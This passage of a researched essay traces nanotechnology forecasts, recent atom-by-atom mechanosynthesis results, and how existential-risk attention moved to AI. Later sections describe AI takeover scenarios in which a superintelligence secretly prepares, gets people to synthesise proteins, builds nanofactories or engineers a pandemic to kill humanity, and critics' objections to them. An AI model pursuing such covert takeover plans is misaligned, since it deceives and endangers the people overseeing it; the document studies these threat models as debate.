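- A well-funded team aims directly at mechanosynthesis. If neglect was the obstacle, the team should soon pass points where scattered laboratories had stopped. If difficulty was the obstacle, it should get stuck at similar points, or advance slowly in spite of the money.
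- Researchers repeat the same operation many times and count the failures. Falling error rates over longer and longer sequences would support Drexler, and error rates that stopped improving would support his critics.
- Chemists compare calculations made in advance with what happens. Good agreement would make the untested parts of *Nanosystems* more believable.
- A machine built by one method makes a useful part of its successor. The whole route from soft to hard machinery depends on this step.

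In 2023 a physicist writing on the EA Forum under the name titotal investigated "diamondoid" nanotechnology, meaning machinery made of diamond-like carbon. The physicist found far more computer modelling than laboratory work and judged, reasonably given the published record at the time, that research had stalled far short of a working device.

### Proteins and DNA

The soft route has advanced furthest in its first stage. Drexler's 1981 plan began with designing proteins that fold into chosen shapes, which was then far beyond chemists. They now do it routinely with the help of AI. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to David Baker for computational protein design, and to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts how proteins fold. DNA is easier still to design with, because its strands pair by simple rules. In DNA origami, researchers choose sequences that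 make strands fold themselves into a planned three-dimensional shape.

Biologists and drug companies paid for work on understanding and designing proteins because they wanted it for their own purposes. The resulting progress owes little to any campaign for nanofactories.

The next stage would be a machine that uses such parts to build something. In 2015, Drexler described one to Open Philanthropy, a kind of 3D printer that would assemble itself from biological molecules and work in solution. Light signals from outside would control tiny stepper motors, which would move the printer's active head along three axes in steps of about a nanometre. The head would remove protective chemical groups from chosen spots on a surface, and building blocks in the liquid would then attach there.

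Drexler conceded that this printer would not be stiff enough to position small molecules, because heat would shake it too much. It would place blocks to within a nanometre, which is several atoms wide, and would build with biological materials. Researchers would still have to develop from it dry, rigid machinery that handles a few atoms at a time. Better protein design helps with the printer's parts, but it does not close the gap Jones pointed out between soft and hard machines.

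### A programme in Ottawa

The Canadian Bank Note Company, which prints money and passports, took up the hard route in about 2017, when it set up a sister company, CBN Nano Technologies, to work on atomically precise manufacturing. Two years later the federal government put in C$40 million. Its aim, according to the Government of Canada's *Minister Bains announces investment that will position Canada as global leader* (2019), was to make the company the first in the world to commercialise the technology. The Canadian technology site BetaKit reported that the bank-note company would supply another C$180 million. Henderson's *Canadian Bank Note Company poised for further diversification* (2019) described a five-year project, which would have ended in 2024.

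Freitas and Merkle, who had been writing about assemblers for decades, joined the work. It is the closest anyone is known to have come to the programme Drexler's side wanted. Its funding is still much smaller than the billion dollars Freitas once thought a nanofactory would need, and it does not follow the soft route Drexler preferred.

#### Turning the microscope round

In a scanning tunnelling microscope, a small electric current flows across the gap between the tip and the sample. Researchers seldom know exactly how the atoms at the end of the tip are arranged. This makes controlled chemistry very difficult, because they know the structure of the sample but not of the tip they bring to it.

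Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, swapped the roles of the probe and the surface. Their probe is a silicon chip, and they build on a clean, flat area at its end. The opposite surface holds thousands of identical molecules, each of which can serve as both a microscope tip and a tool. Each molecule has a rigid cage for a body, three legs that attach it to the surface, and a head of two carbon atoms capped with an iodine atom.

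To remove one hydrogen atom from the chip, the team:

1. uses a molecule to make an image of the chip and picks the target atom
2. raises the voltage until the iodine cap comes off, which leaves a highly reactive carbon atom at the top of the molecule
3. lines up the molecule with the target to within a fraction of an atom's width
4. turns the voltage off and brings the two together, going 50 trillionths of a metre deeper at each attempt until something changes
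5. moves the chip over a fresh molecule and makes another image to see what happened

This worked in 27 of 28 trials, at 4.4 degrees above absolute zero. The voltage was off during the reaction, so the movement alone caused it, and the experiment therefore counts as mechanosynthesis in Drexler's sense.

#### Adding carbon

Construction requires adding atoms as well as removing them. In May 2026, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues reported adding them in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*. They began with silicon whose surface atoms all carried hydrogen, which makes the surface unreactive. They removed two hydrogens to leave a pair of reactive spots, then pressed the two-carbon head of a molecule, held on a chip, against them. When they pulled the chip away, the carbon usually stayed behind and bridged the two spots.

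They repeated the operation with new molecules to draw an X from nine of these units, eighteen carbon atoms in all. They also added a second pair of carbons to one already in place, forming a chain of four. To test the method's reliability, they built two such chains side by side in four steps and counted the outcomes of many attempts at each step.

| Step | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Place one two-carbon unit | 184 of 197 | 93% |
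| Place a second unit beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one unit to four carbons | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the other to four carbons | 27 of 32 | 84% |

If the steps are independent, a run of all four would succeed about 70% of the time.

Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, tried the same tool on bare silicon, where every surface atom can react. The tool left its carbon on the surface in only 107 of 197 attempts, or 54%. Often it pulled a silicon atom out of the surface instead. This unpredictability limited the team to about five operations in a row when aiming for a particular structure.

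The team then redesigned the tool, shortening the molecule's legs and replacing the germanium atom that held its head with a carbon atom, which holds the head more firmly. The new tool never left its carbon behind. It removed a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 attempts at 77 kelvin. The team used it to carve structures by removing about ten atoms one after another, and could sometimes clear away a stray silicon atom that an earlier step had left on the surface.

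All three papers are preprints by the company's staff. The researchers identify what they have built by comparing microscope images with simulations, and they acknowledge that they cannot determine every detail of the bonding from the images alone. The counts are large enough that the basic operations are unlikely to be flukes, but replication by another laboratory would make the evidence much stronger.

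### The old objections after these experiments

Smalley wrote in 2003 that chemists could not get precise reactions from "simple mechanical motion along a few degrees of freedom". He was wrong about the particular reactions the Ottawa team carried out. The team got precise reactions from motion along one degree of freedom, in a vacuum, without water or anything resembling an enzyme.

Smalley's "sticky fingers", however, turned out to be a real engineering problem. When the chip pulls away from the tool, the carbon is bonded to both and goes with whichever bond survives. Blue and colleagues calculated that the two bonds were nearly equal in strength, at 5.21 and 5.18 electronvolts, and on bare silicon the results split almost evenly. Strengthening the bond on the tool's side made the tool keep its carbon every time. A chemist can therefore adjust the stickiness, as Drexler's side had argued,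 but only by designing and testing a tool for each job.

The list of reliable reactions is also still short: removing hydrogen, removing silicon, adding a pair of carbon atoms, and adding another pair on top. Drexler had said that engineers would respond to a wrong product by changing the conditions, and the team did that when it covered the silicon with hydrogen or altered the tool. Nobody knows how many more reactions this approach will make reliable.

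The experiments also support Jones's concern about surfaces. When the team removed silicon atoms from certain neighbouring positions, the atoms around the holes spontaneously moved and formed new pairs, even at 4 degrees above absolute zero. A designer who wanted the original arrangement would have to account for this.

The National Academies' caution about predictions was also justified. On hydrogen-covered silicon, Cowie and colleagues calculated that the bond on the tool's side was very slightly stronger than the bond on the silicon side, which gives no reason to expect the carbon to leave the tool. Yet it left in the great majority of attempts. The calculation used a simplified model and the difference was tiny, so the mismatch is not a serious error. But *Nanosystems* depends on long chains of untried reactions, and here the outcome of a single step was hard to predict.

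### How far this is from a nanofactory

The distance is easiest to see next to Drexler's own specifications.

| | Drexler's nanofactory | CBN's published results |
|---|---|---|
| Product | An object weighing a kilogram | A pattern of 18 carbon atoms |
| Errors | About one in a trillion operations | 3% to 16% when adding carbon; none in 163 silicon removals |
| Speed | Over a million operations per second in each device | One operation at a time, with images in between |
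| Temperature | About room temperature | 4 degrees above absolute zero, or 77 for removing silicon |
| Tools | Reloaded and used again | A fresh molecule for each transfer |
| Copying itself | Yes | No |

Errors compound quickly. If each placement succeeds 97% of the time, a hundred in a row will all succeed only about 5% of the time. The silicon-removing tool's perfect record is weak evidence of the reliability a factory needs, since a hundred successes in a hundred attempts are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. Repairing mistakes along the way would help, but a factory would have to detect them without stopping to make an image after every step.

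The gap in scale is larger still. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms. A single device that placed two atoms at a time, a million times a second, would take about 800 billion years to assemble them. To finish in 10,000 seconds, as *Nanosystems* proposes, a factory would need about 2.5 × 10^15 such devices. Nobody could make that many by hand, so the scheme depends on machines that make more machines. Nothing CBN has built so far has moving parts, and the microscope it builds with was made by people in ordinary workshops.

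Faster operation would help with some of this. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reported that Oak Ridge National Laboratory researchers had developed an AI system that manipulates individual molecules. Such a system could take over slow, repetitive work from human operators, but it would not by itself give them new reactions or a way to run a million billion tools at once.

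CBN does not promise a nanofactory in its papers either. It mentions applications in molecular electronics and quantum devices on silicon, where a few well-placed atoms can be valuable. If those products sell, the revenue could pay for better tools and longer sequences. The products could also occupy the company for decades, much as profitable sensors did in the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's scenario about a postponed goal.

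### Which explanation fits better

CBN's record partly supports Drexler and Hall. A team with its own budget, chemists and specially built microscope carried out operations that people had discussed since the 1980s but scattered laboratories had not turned into a repeatable method. Someone could probably have done this earlier if a government had wanted it enough.

But the same record makes it hard to believe that money was the only obstacle to building a nanofactory after the 1990s. Phoenix had guessed in 2003 that within a decade a successful programme might cost only $100 million. The Ottawa project planned to spend more than that, but seven years after the government joined it, the largest published carbon pattern had eighteen atoms. Jones's estimate has held up better. He had told Open Philanthropy that about $150 million over ten years would significantly grow the field, but he did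 not suggest that it would be enough to build a nanofactory.

The comparison is an imperfect test. The company chose one of several routes and may know more than it has published, and a programme ten times the size might have tried many approaches at once. Early steps can also be the slowest, and this team had to invent its instrument before it could place an atom. If the number of consecutive reliable operations rises from ten to thousands over the next few years, the case that neglect was the main obstacle will look much stronger.

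On present evidence, neglect probably delayed the first stage of the field's work by years, perhaps decades, but difficulty better explains why nanofactories were not close in 2010 or 2020. Even a well-funded programme begun in 1992 would have had to develop the tools, find the reactions, reduce the errors and then build machines that build machines. CBN has begun the first two of these steps.

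## How priorities moved from nanotechnology to AI, 2000–2026

By the time CBN Nano Technologies first bonded carbon atoms to silicon, few of the people who had expected nanofactories by 2015 were still mainly concerned with them. Most of the organisations they had founded or influenced now worked on AI or had become largely inactive. These groups came to prioritise AI at different times. The Singularity Institute had worked on AI since its founding, while researchers in Oxford still treated AI and nanotechnology as comparable dangers in 2008.

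### From building AI to trying to stop it

The Singularity Institute focused on AI from the start, but its aim changed. In 2000 its founders wanted to write a seed AI as fast as they could, partly to get ahead of nanotechnology. Yudkowsky soon began thinking about how to design one safely, and in 2001 the institute published his long essay *Creating Friendly AI*, but he still expected the institute to build the AI itself. He stopped favoring speed once he no longer believed that a superintelligence would be benevolent by default. Over the following decade the staff turned to researching how to give an AI goals that people could live with and that would survive the AI's attempts to improve itself. The institute took the name MIRI in 2013 and had a technical research agenda on the subject by 2015.

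In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they asked governments to halt work on superintelligence worldwide. Yudkowsky, who in 2000 had told supporters to evade AI regulation, now wanted something close to the relinquishment that Joy had proposed.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

In July 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute held a four-day conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risks. On the last morning Yudkowsky spoke about AI, and then Treder and Phoenix spoke about molecular manufacturing.

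#### The 2008 survey

The organisers also used an informal questionnaire to ask participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported the median answers.

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
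| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | Not asked | Not asked | 19% |

Participants ranked nanotechnology weapons and superintelligent AI as equally the most likely causes of extinction, but thought the weapons more likely to kill a million or a billion people. The median estimate for AI was the same for a billion deaths as for extinction, while the median for nanotechnology weapons was half as high for extinction as for a billion deaths. Participants seem to have thought an AI disaster would either kill everyone or kill far fewer than a billion people, though medians from separate questions are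 a rough guide to any one person's beliefs.

The survey is weak evidence about the risks themselves. Sandberg and Bostrom did not state how many people replied, and they left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. They advised readers to treat the results with caution. The answers are also hard to reconcile. The median chance of extinction from nanotechnology weapons is higher than the median for all wars, which makes sense only if people expected somebody to use such weapons outside a war.

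The 2008 survey is better evidence of what this group thought worth worrying about. Some of the circle's early predicted dates for nanotechnology were already close, yet it still tied for first place among the risks. The question's wording allowed this, because someone who no longer expected nanofactories by 2015 could still expect them by 2070 and answer 5%. The participants' advice to policymakers split along familiar lines. Some wanted no funding for nanotechnology, AI or drugs and devices that enhance thinking, while others wanted crash programmes to put them in the right hands.

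#### *Superintelligence*

In his 2002 ranking, Bostrom put the misuse of nanotechnology first and badly programmed superintelligence fourth. About ten years later, he still named advanced biotechnology, molecular nanotechnology and machine intelligence as sources of significant existential risk. In 2014 he published *Superintelligence*, which was about machine intelligence alone. The book sold widely and introduced many readers to the idea that an AI might be impossible to control.

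In Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, nanotechnology appears mainly as a tool an AI might use. In one passage, Bostrom imagined an AI that prepares in secret and then has nanofactories release nerve gas or mosquito-like robots all over the world at once. Phoenix had earlier worried about governments having very similar machines.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, another philosopher at the institute, put the chance that unaligned AI would cause an existential catastrophe within a century at one in ten. He grouped nanotechnology with other human-made risks, to which he gave a combined chance of one in fifty. These estimates cannot be compared directly with a conference median, because they are one person's judgement and cover permanent collapse and tyranny as well as extinction. Still, nanotechnology had shared first place in 2008 and now had no separate estimate.

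### Drexler, Foresight and the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology

Drexler took up AI without renouncing nanotechnology. In 2013 he published *Radical Abundance*, another book on atomically precise manufacturing (APM), and early in 2015 he was still suggesting topics for researchers who might work on APM policy. In October 2024 he was involved in releasing MSEP.one, free software for designing molecular structures. His main work on AI is *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 210-page report he wrote for the Future of Humanity Institute in 2019. He argued that very capable AI could take the form of many separate services, each doing a limited job and some developing new services, whereas other writers had tended to imagine a single agent with goals of its own. He had made a similar change in nanotechnology when he replaced the free-floating assembler with the nanofactory.

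The Foresight Institute first moved further into nanotechnology, renaming itself the Foresight Nanotech Institute in May 2005. It went back to its old name in June 2009, but that doesn't prove that anyone there had lost faith in nanofactories. It has since spread its work over several fields and now lists AI for science and safety first and nanotechnology second, followed by biotechnology, neurotechnology and space. It still awards its Feynman Prizes for nanotechnology every year.

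The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology did not turn to AI. Phoenix was still speaking for it in 2014, but Open Philanthropy could find no revenue figures for 2013, and by 2022 a researcher surveying the field knew of no relevant recent work from it. Its founders had built the organisation around a technology they thought likely by 2015. When that year came, they had no other subject to work on, and few other people had taken up the thirty studies they thought were needed.

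### Open Philanthropy's review of 2015

By then, a new kind of funder, Open Philanthropy, had begun to look at these risks. It wanted to compare causes and give money where it would do the most good. Its June 2015 review of APM was a "shallow investigation", the staff's term for a brief look to help them decide whether a subject deserved more of their time. They chose APM because books on global catastrophic risks discussed it and because governments and philanthropists appeared to be ignoring it.

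#### Five interviews

The staff interviewed Drexler, Phoenix, Jones, Moriarty and Marblestone, who was also the foundation's scientific adviser. They read documents that Drexler supplied and listened to three audiobooks on the subject. Most of what they learned about the case for APM came from Drexler, because he had done so much of the work.

The interviewees generally found it plausible that some form of APM was possible, but disagreed about when it would arrive. Drexler and Phoenix gave conditional forecasts of about a decade, while the other three thought a version powerful enough to be dangerous was further away. The staff could not tell how much the interviewees actually disagreed, because APM has no precise definition and people who gave different dates might have had different machines in mind.

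#### Risks and warning

The staff worried most about weapons, largely for the reasons Phoenix had given them. They guessed that drones and uranium-enrichment centrifuges would be among the most worrying products, and thought a terrorist group with one factory might arm itself cheaply.

They were highly uncertain whether grey goo was possible and whether anyone would want to make it. None of the interviewees treated it as their top concern, and Jones and Marblestone thought it was remote and perhaps unlikely.

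The interviewees thought it extremely unlikely that dangerous capabilities would surprise anyone who watched the field closely, unless a government developed them in secret. They disagreed about how plausible that was. According to notes reproduced in the online discussion *Is nanotechnology such as APM important for EAs to work on*, Drexler told GiveWell in October 2014 that measurable advances in mechanical parts and building materials would come before the mature technology. He thought a secret project "implausible in the present climate". The foundation's staff were less sure, and listed the likely length of the warning as an open question.

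#### What a donor could do

The staff described four things a philanthropist might pay for, with doubts about most of them:

- Meetings and studies to help scientists agree on whether APM is feasible and how to develop it. Earlier attempts had run into difficulty.
- Policy research on arms control, surveillance, economic effects and the consequences for AI. This would probably achieve little until scientists agreed on feasibility.
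- Research and development, either to enlarge the field or to steer it. The staff did not know whether faster progress would do more good than harm.
- Monitoring, with more research to follow if advanced capabilities came closer.

Drexler knew of no technical research agenda for making APM safer. He suggested that engineers could design nanofactories to make only a limited range of products, excluding weapons, but nobody could yet test such a restriction. Even a donor convinced that nanofactories were dangerous would therefore have had trouble finding anyone to fund. For AI, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute, a charity founded in 2014, had both proposed research that people could begin immediately.

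Open Philanthropy's staff concluded that atomically precise manufacturing (APM) received little attention but did not yet pose a significant risk. The organization is not known to have started a grant programme on APM afterwards. In 2016 it announced that the risks of advanced AI would be a major priority that year, and AI became one of its main areas of giving.

The review is a fair account of why a careful donor would pass over nanotechnology in 2015. The staff gave no probability of catastrophe and did not try to settle the technical dispute, so the review is not an estimate of the danger. "Not yet a significant risk" also leaves open how large the risk might become.

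### Estimates since 2022

Ben Snodin, who had a doctorate in DNA nanotechnology and had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, made the most detailed attempt to reopen the question. In *A new database of nanotechnology strategy resources* (2022), he repeated his "wild guess" that there was a 1–2% chance of advanced nanotechnology arriving within a couple of decades without transformative AI. He used "transformative AI" to mean AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, and "advanced nanotechnology" to mean atomically precise manufacturing (APM) and any other nanoscale machinery with comparable manufacturing power.

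He thought there was a 20–70% chance that the technology was possible even for a very advanced civilisation. If it was possible, his median date for its arrival was about 2110, nearly a century later than the date Drexler had given *Wired*. He guessed that in 35 years researchers had made perhaps a tenth of the progress needed.

The chance of nanotechnology by 2040 also depended on AI. Snodin multiplied three guesses:

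- 16% that transformative AI arrives by 2040
- 50% that advanced nanotechnology is feasible
- 40% that, if both of these hold, somebody develops the nanotechnology after the AI arrives but before 2040

The product is about 3%. Adding the 1–2% for nanotechnology without transformative AI gives a total of 4–5%, more than half of which comes from cases in which AI arrives first. Snodin called his numbers very made up and invited readers to replace them. Someone who changed only the chance of transformative AI by 2040, to 50%, would get 10% from the AI cases alone, so their nanotechnology forecast would depend mostly on their AI forecast.

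One reader put the chance of having the technology by 2040 without transformative AI below 1 in 10,000, at least a hundred times lower than Snodin's estimate. He argued that a small number of researchers would need to make several breakthroughs in a row, without profit or an arms race to speed up the work. Snodin accepted that the world was not on course to have the technology by then, but kept his higher estimate, partly to allow for surprises. He said he would value a convincing case for the lower estimate.

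Even on his own figures, Snodin suggested only a modest effort, with two or three people each giving at least half their time to the subject within three years. For a newcomer equally suited to several fields, he ranked nanotechnology strategy a bit below AI safety, AI governance and biological risks.

The careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours published a profile of APM in August 2022, based largely on his work and the Open Philanthropy review. It rated work on APM "potentially top depending on fit". By December 2025 it had changed the rating to "sometimes recommended". The text accompanying the two ratings is almost the same, so the change may have been more to the charity's labels than to its view of APM.

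In the profile, 80,000 Hours cited Snodin's estimate that the equivalent of about one full-time person was working on nanotechnology strategy in 2022, and recommended at least two or three. But its staff thought people were more likely to face an existential threat from nuclear weapons or transformative AI. They also noted that warning signs would probably appear first, such as companies forming to develop the technology. CBN Nano Technologies was already such a company, though its published results are still a very long way from anything dangerous.

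Few people have taken up the subject since. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2024), Shvydun, Bristot and Sato complained that older, speculative papers still dominated discussion of the risks and benefits. Snodin, who now uses the name Benedict Bruckamp, moved to AI and has since worked for the UK AI Security Institute, contracted for METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and led model evaluations at SaferAI.

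### Why the priorities changed

According to one later observer, nanotechnology was among the most discussed existential risks until about 2010, after which discussion declined with little public explanation. None of the four usual explanations fits the dates in every case.

#### Nanotechnology disappointed

Missed forecast dates explain what happened to the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which had based its case for attention on urgency. They also help to explain the lack of new recruits. In 2013 Robin Hanson guessed that something like Drexler's technology was 100 to 300 years away. The same year, a contributor to the website LessWrong who had been 27 when *Engines of Creation* appeared complained that nobody held Drexler to account for predicting that medicine would overtake ageing in his generation's lifetime.

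Disappointment with nanotechnology came too late to explain the turn to AI. The Singularity Institute chose AI in 2000, and by 2004 Yudkowsky had disowned his belief in benevolent superintelligence. Almost all the circle's predicted dates for nanotechnology were still in the future at that point. Disappointment also fails to explain why people turned to AI in particular, since AI ran late too. Yudkowsky had hoped to finish a seed AI by 2010, and anyone who dropped nanotechnology for missing its dates would have had the same reason to drop AI.

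#### A superintelligence would build it anyway

Bostrom argued for developing superintelligence before nanotechnology because it could help with nanotechnology's dangers. A related argument is that a superintelligence would be the most likely inventor of nanofactories. If either is right, someone who fears nanotechnology has reason to work on AI without having to dismiss that fear.

This reasoning fits the Singularity Institute's original plan, and it still influences what people choose to work on. Snodin and 80,000 Hours both doubted that current research on nanotechnology strategy would be much use if advanced AI invented the technology. But the argument was already in print in 2002, when Bostrom himself ranked nanotechnology above AI, and in 2008 the conference participants still rated the two equal. The argument seems to have changed people's priorities only when they also came to think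 that AI would probably arrive first.

#### Deep learning made progress in AI visible

In 2012 a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players, and ChatGPT reached the public in late 2022. Over the same period, nanotechnology produced no comparable results that people outside the laboratory could see.

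These dates are far too late to explain Yudkowsky's turn to AI. They also fit Bostrom's poorly, since he was working on *Superintelligence* before most people had heard of deep learning and did not rest his case on it. They fit the growth of the field much better. By the early 2020s hundreds of people were working on AI safety, many of whom had trained in machine learning and could test their ideas on real systems. They could also cite those systems as a reason for the work, whereas nanotechnology campaigners had never had such systems to cite.

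#### People and donors moved

Drexler, Snodin and the large donors all moved towards AI. So few people worked on nanotechnology that a handful of departures mattered a great deal. If one person was doing all the strategy work in 2022, the field could nearly end when that person changed jobs.

This explanation is incomplete, because people and donors had reasons for their choices. But it does show how the shift could continue after the original reasons had started it. Once there were grants, jobs and colleagues in AI, a young researcher worried about extinction would find it easy to join the field and hard to do anything else. The Open Philanthropy review shows this process from the side of a donor, who could find AI research to fund but only disagreement about whether nanotechnology was a subject at all.

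Judging by these dates, Yudkowsky focused on AI for reasons specific to AI, missed forecasts weakened the groups that worked only on nanotechnology, and deep learning brought in most of the people now in the field. The belief that AI would come first connects the early and later choices to focus on AI, and it probably did more than any missed forecast to keep older members from returning to nanotechnology.

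### Who changed their minds

Only a few people are known to have held the old view and then given it up, and they gave up different parts of it. It is therefore misleading to say that the community changed its mind.

| Person or group | What changed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | He stopped expecting superintelligence to be benevolent, and later opposed building it | He had put AI first since before 2000 |
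| Bostrom | Nanotechnology fell from the top of his concerns, and AI replaced it | He thought the order in which technologies arrive matters |
| Drexler | He took up AI as a research subject | He still works on molecular design |
| Phoenix | He came to prefer slow, public development to a single fast programme | He went on treating nanofactories as a serious danger |
| Foresight Institute | AI moved to the head of its fields | It still supports nanotechnology |

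Bostrom comes closest to a straightforward convert from nanotechnology to AI. He once ranked AI fourth among the dangers and later wrote a book about it, but he did not publish a retraction.

A community's priorities can change a lot even if hardly anyone in it changes their mind, because newcomers can bring different priorities. Most people now working on AI risk are newcomers. Someone who joined through a machine-learning degree in 2020, or through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with time and money, had probably never expected a nanofactory by 2015. No published survey gives the exact proportions, but the hundreds of people in the field cannot all have come from a circle in which only a few had ever worked full time on nanotechnology.

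### Nanotechnology inside arguments about AI

Nanotechnology still appears in the AI literature, mostly as something an AI might use against people. The best-known example is a story in Yudkowsky's 2022 essay "AGI Ruin". A superintelligent AI designs proteins, emails instructions to a laboratory that makes them, and persuades somebody to mix them. The proteins assemble into a simple nanofactory, which builds better machinery. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a 2023 essay by the physicist titotal, recounts how this machinery then makes diamond-like "bacteria" that replicate using solar power, spread through the air and into people's bodies, and then kill everyone at the same moment.

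This scenario is Drexler's 1981 route from proteins to hard machinery, run in secret by an AI. Yudkowsky called it a lower bound, meaning that a superintelligence could do at least this well and would probably find something better. An AI that killed everybody with a virus would soon lose the people who run its power stations and make its chips. He has argued that it would therefore need its own manufacturing before killing everybody, which the nanofactory would provide. When listeners reject nanotechnology but insist on an example, he sometimes describes a pandemic in which the AI controls a drug that holds off the disease, and keeps a small workforce alive to maintain its machines while it builds replacements for the workers. He has found that this sounds less like science fiction to people.

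#### Objections from physics and from the laboratory

Some critics doubt that the machines could work. *Grey goo is unlikely*, an essay on LessWrong, considers ways a tiny replicator might be better than any living thing and finds a difficulty in each. A replicator cannot melt its raw material as a 3D printer does, because large temperature differences even out almost instantly at that scale. One built from rare elements would run out of them, just as a shortage of iron often limits algae growth. These are good objections to particular designs, but they are less conclusive against designs nobody has thought of yet, which Yudkowsky expects from a superintelligence.

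Others accept that the machines may be possible but doubt that intelligence alone could produce them quickly. They argue that building nanotechnology would take years of experiments, even with an AI designing it. An AI might need fewer experiments than people do, but each one would still take time, equipment and somebody's cooperation. The Ottawa team had difficulty calculating whether a pair of carbon atoms would detach from its tool, a small example of why simulation might not be enough. A superintelligence might calculate much better, but nobody knows how much improvement the physics allows.

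Another objection is that an AI able to invent nanofactories would probably arrive after weaker AIs had transformed medicine, surveillance and defence, so it might face a world far better protected than today's. Whether that helps depends on how quickly one generation of AI follows another and on who controls the defences.

In the discussion of *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, titotal replied to critics that he had examined one proposed weapon and had never claimed to refute AI risk as a whole.

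#### Whether the argument needs nanotechnology

In *For FAI* ("friendly AI"), a 2013 LessWrong discussion, a poster with some experience of materials science asked people to stop using nanotechnology in arguments about AI risk. He found superhuman AI easier to believe in than programmable replicators, and pointed out that a story containing both must be less probable than one containing only the AI. He also thought the arguments didn't need nanotechnology, since an AI that was merely better than people at politics could manipulate institutions, rig elections and make allies. He was nervous about showing such material to his colleagues, and said that if he had encountered the step from smart computers to nanobots earlier, he would have dismissed the whole subject as soft science fiction.

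Several people agreed with him. One had always taken nanotechnology as a stand-in for any powerful new invention, and thought an AI with a dozen such inventions to choose from would very likely manage at least one. Others defended the original example. One wrote that a bacterium can copy itself in twenty minutes, so even machinery that copied itself no faster could transform a planet if somebody directed it like an industrial project. A sceptic replied that bacteria have not consumed the Earth despite having had billions of years to do it.

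Yudkowsky has often said that his conclusion does not depend on nanotechnology. He is probably right that a superintelligence could defeat humanity by other means, but nanotechnology affects how quickly it could do so. Without easy nanofactories, an AI would have to rely for years on mines, power stations and chip plants that people run, or build robots to replace the workers. Either would be hard to hide, so people might notice and have time to fight back. To kill everyone on the same day without warning, an AI would need something very like the machinery that Drexler described in 1986, and would have to develop it in far less time than human advocates of nanotechnology have already spent.

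## What the failed forecast says about confident forecasts of AI

In 1999 Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology would probably destroy humanity, perhaps before 2015, unless a superintelligence arrived first. By 2022 he thought AI was almost certain to kill everyone. People who know about the first forecast often treat it as a reason to discount the second. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A group of people confidently predicted that nanotechnology would arrive soon and threaten human survival.
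2. It did not arrive.
3. The same people now make similar predictions about AI.
4. Their predictions about AI therefore deserve less trust.

The third step is true of Yudkowsky and a few others. Most people who now work on AI risk never forecast nanofactories, so that failure doesn't count against them. But some of them may have taken their views from Yudkowsky, directly or through others, and any reason to trust his forecasts less would also apply to those views.

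The second step mainly concerns timing. Nobody has built a nanofactory, so nobody has found out whether one would be as dangerous as the circle feared. The failed forecast is therefore good evidence that these forecasters were too sure about dates, but weaker evidence about their judgement of dangers.

Even if the conclusion is right, it does not show that AI is safe. Someone who fears AI only because Yudkowsky does should fear it less after learning about his record, but that record does not undermine other reasons for fearing AI.

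### Garfinkel's case against deferring to Yudkowsky

The best-known version of the argument is Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, agreed that AI might be the most important existential risk. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage. He argued only that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time. He worried that newcomers were more frightened than they needed to be, and that a community that overestimated one danger would neglect others.

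His first example was nanotechnology. He quoted a 1999 essay in which Yudkowsky guessed that it would arrive "no later than 2010" and called its deliberate misuse a virtual certainty. In the same passage, Yudkowsky mentioned a graph of the smallest amount of material that people could manipulate, which he remembered as reaching the atomic scale in about 2035. Yudkowsky set that trend aside for a date about twenty-five years earlier because the graph predated the scanning tunnelling microscope and laboratories kept reporting encouraging news.

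Garfinkel's second example was the Singularity Institute's schedule for building AI. In 2001 Yudkowsky apparently expected the institute's AI to surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. The institute sponsored a new programming language, Flare, to help write the AI.

The next three examples are disagreements more than failed forecasts, because other researchers still defend Yudkowsky on all of them. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky described a small team that finds a few deep insights and, with little computing power, builds an AI that rapidly improves itself. Garfinkel pointed out that progress since then had depended on enormous amounts of computing and data. He also thought Yudkowsky had twice treated arguments for AI risk as much more rigorous than they were, first in his early work and later when he relied on theorems about rational choice.

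Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" in their heading and wrote that a fuller survey would surely make Yudkowsky look better. He admitted in a footnote that picking out someone's failures is normally bad. He hoped it was fair here because Yudkowsky was already highly respected and often drew attention to his own successes. That is a reasonable defence of publishing the list, but a reader cannot tell from a list of failures how often someone is right. Garfinkel later conceded that he had not done enough to support his main claim about deference.

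### His age, his disavowal and the price of original work

Yudkowsky was about twenty when he made the nanotechnology forecast. One critic of Garfinkel compared quoting it to digging up somebody's school essays. On his website, Yudkowsky asks readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name.

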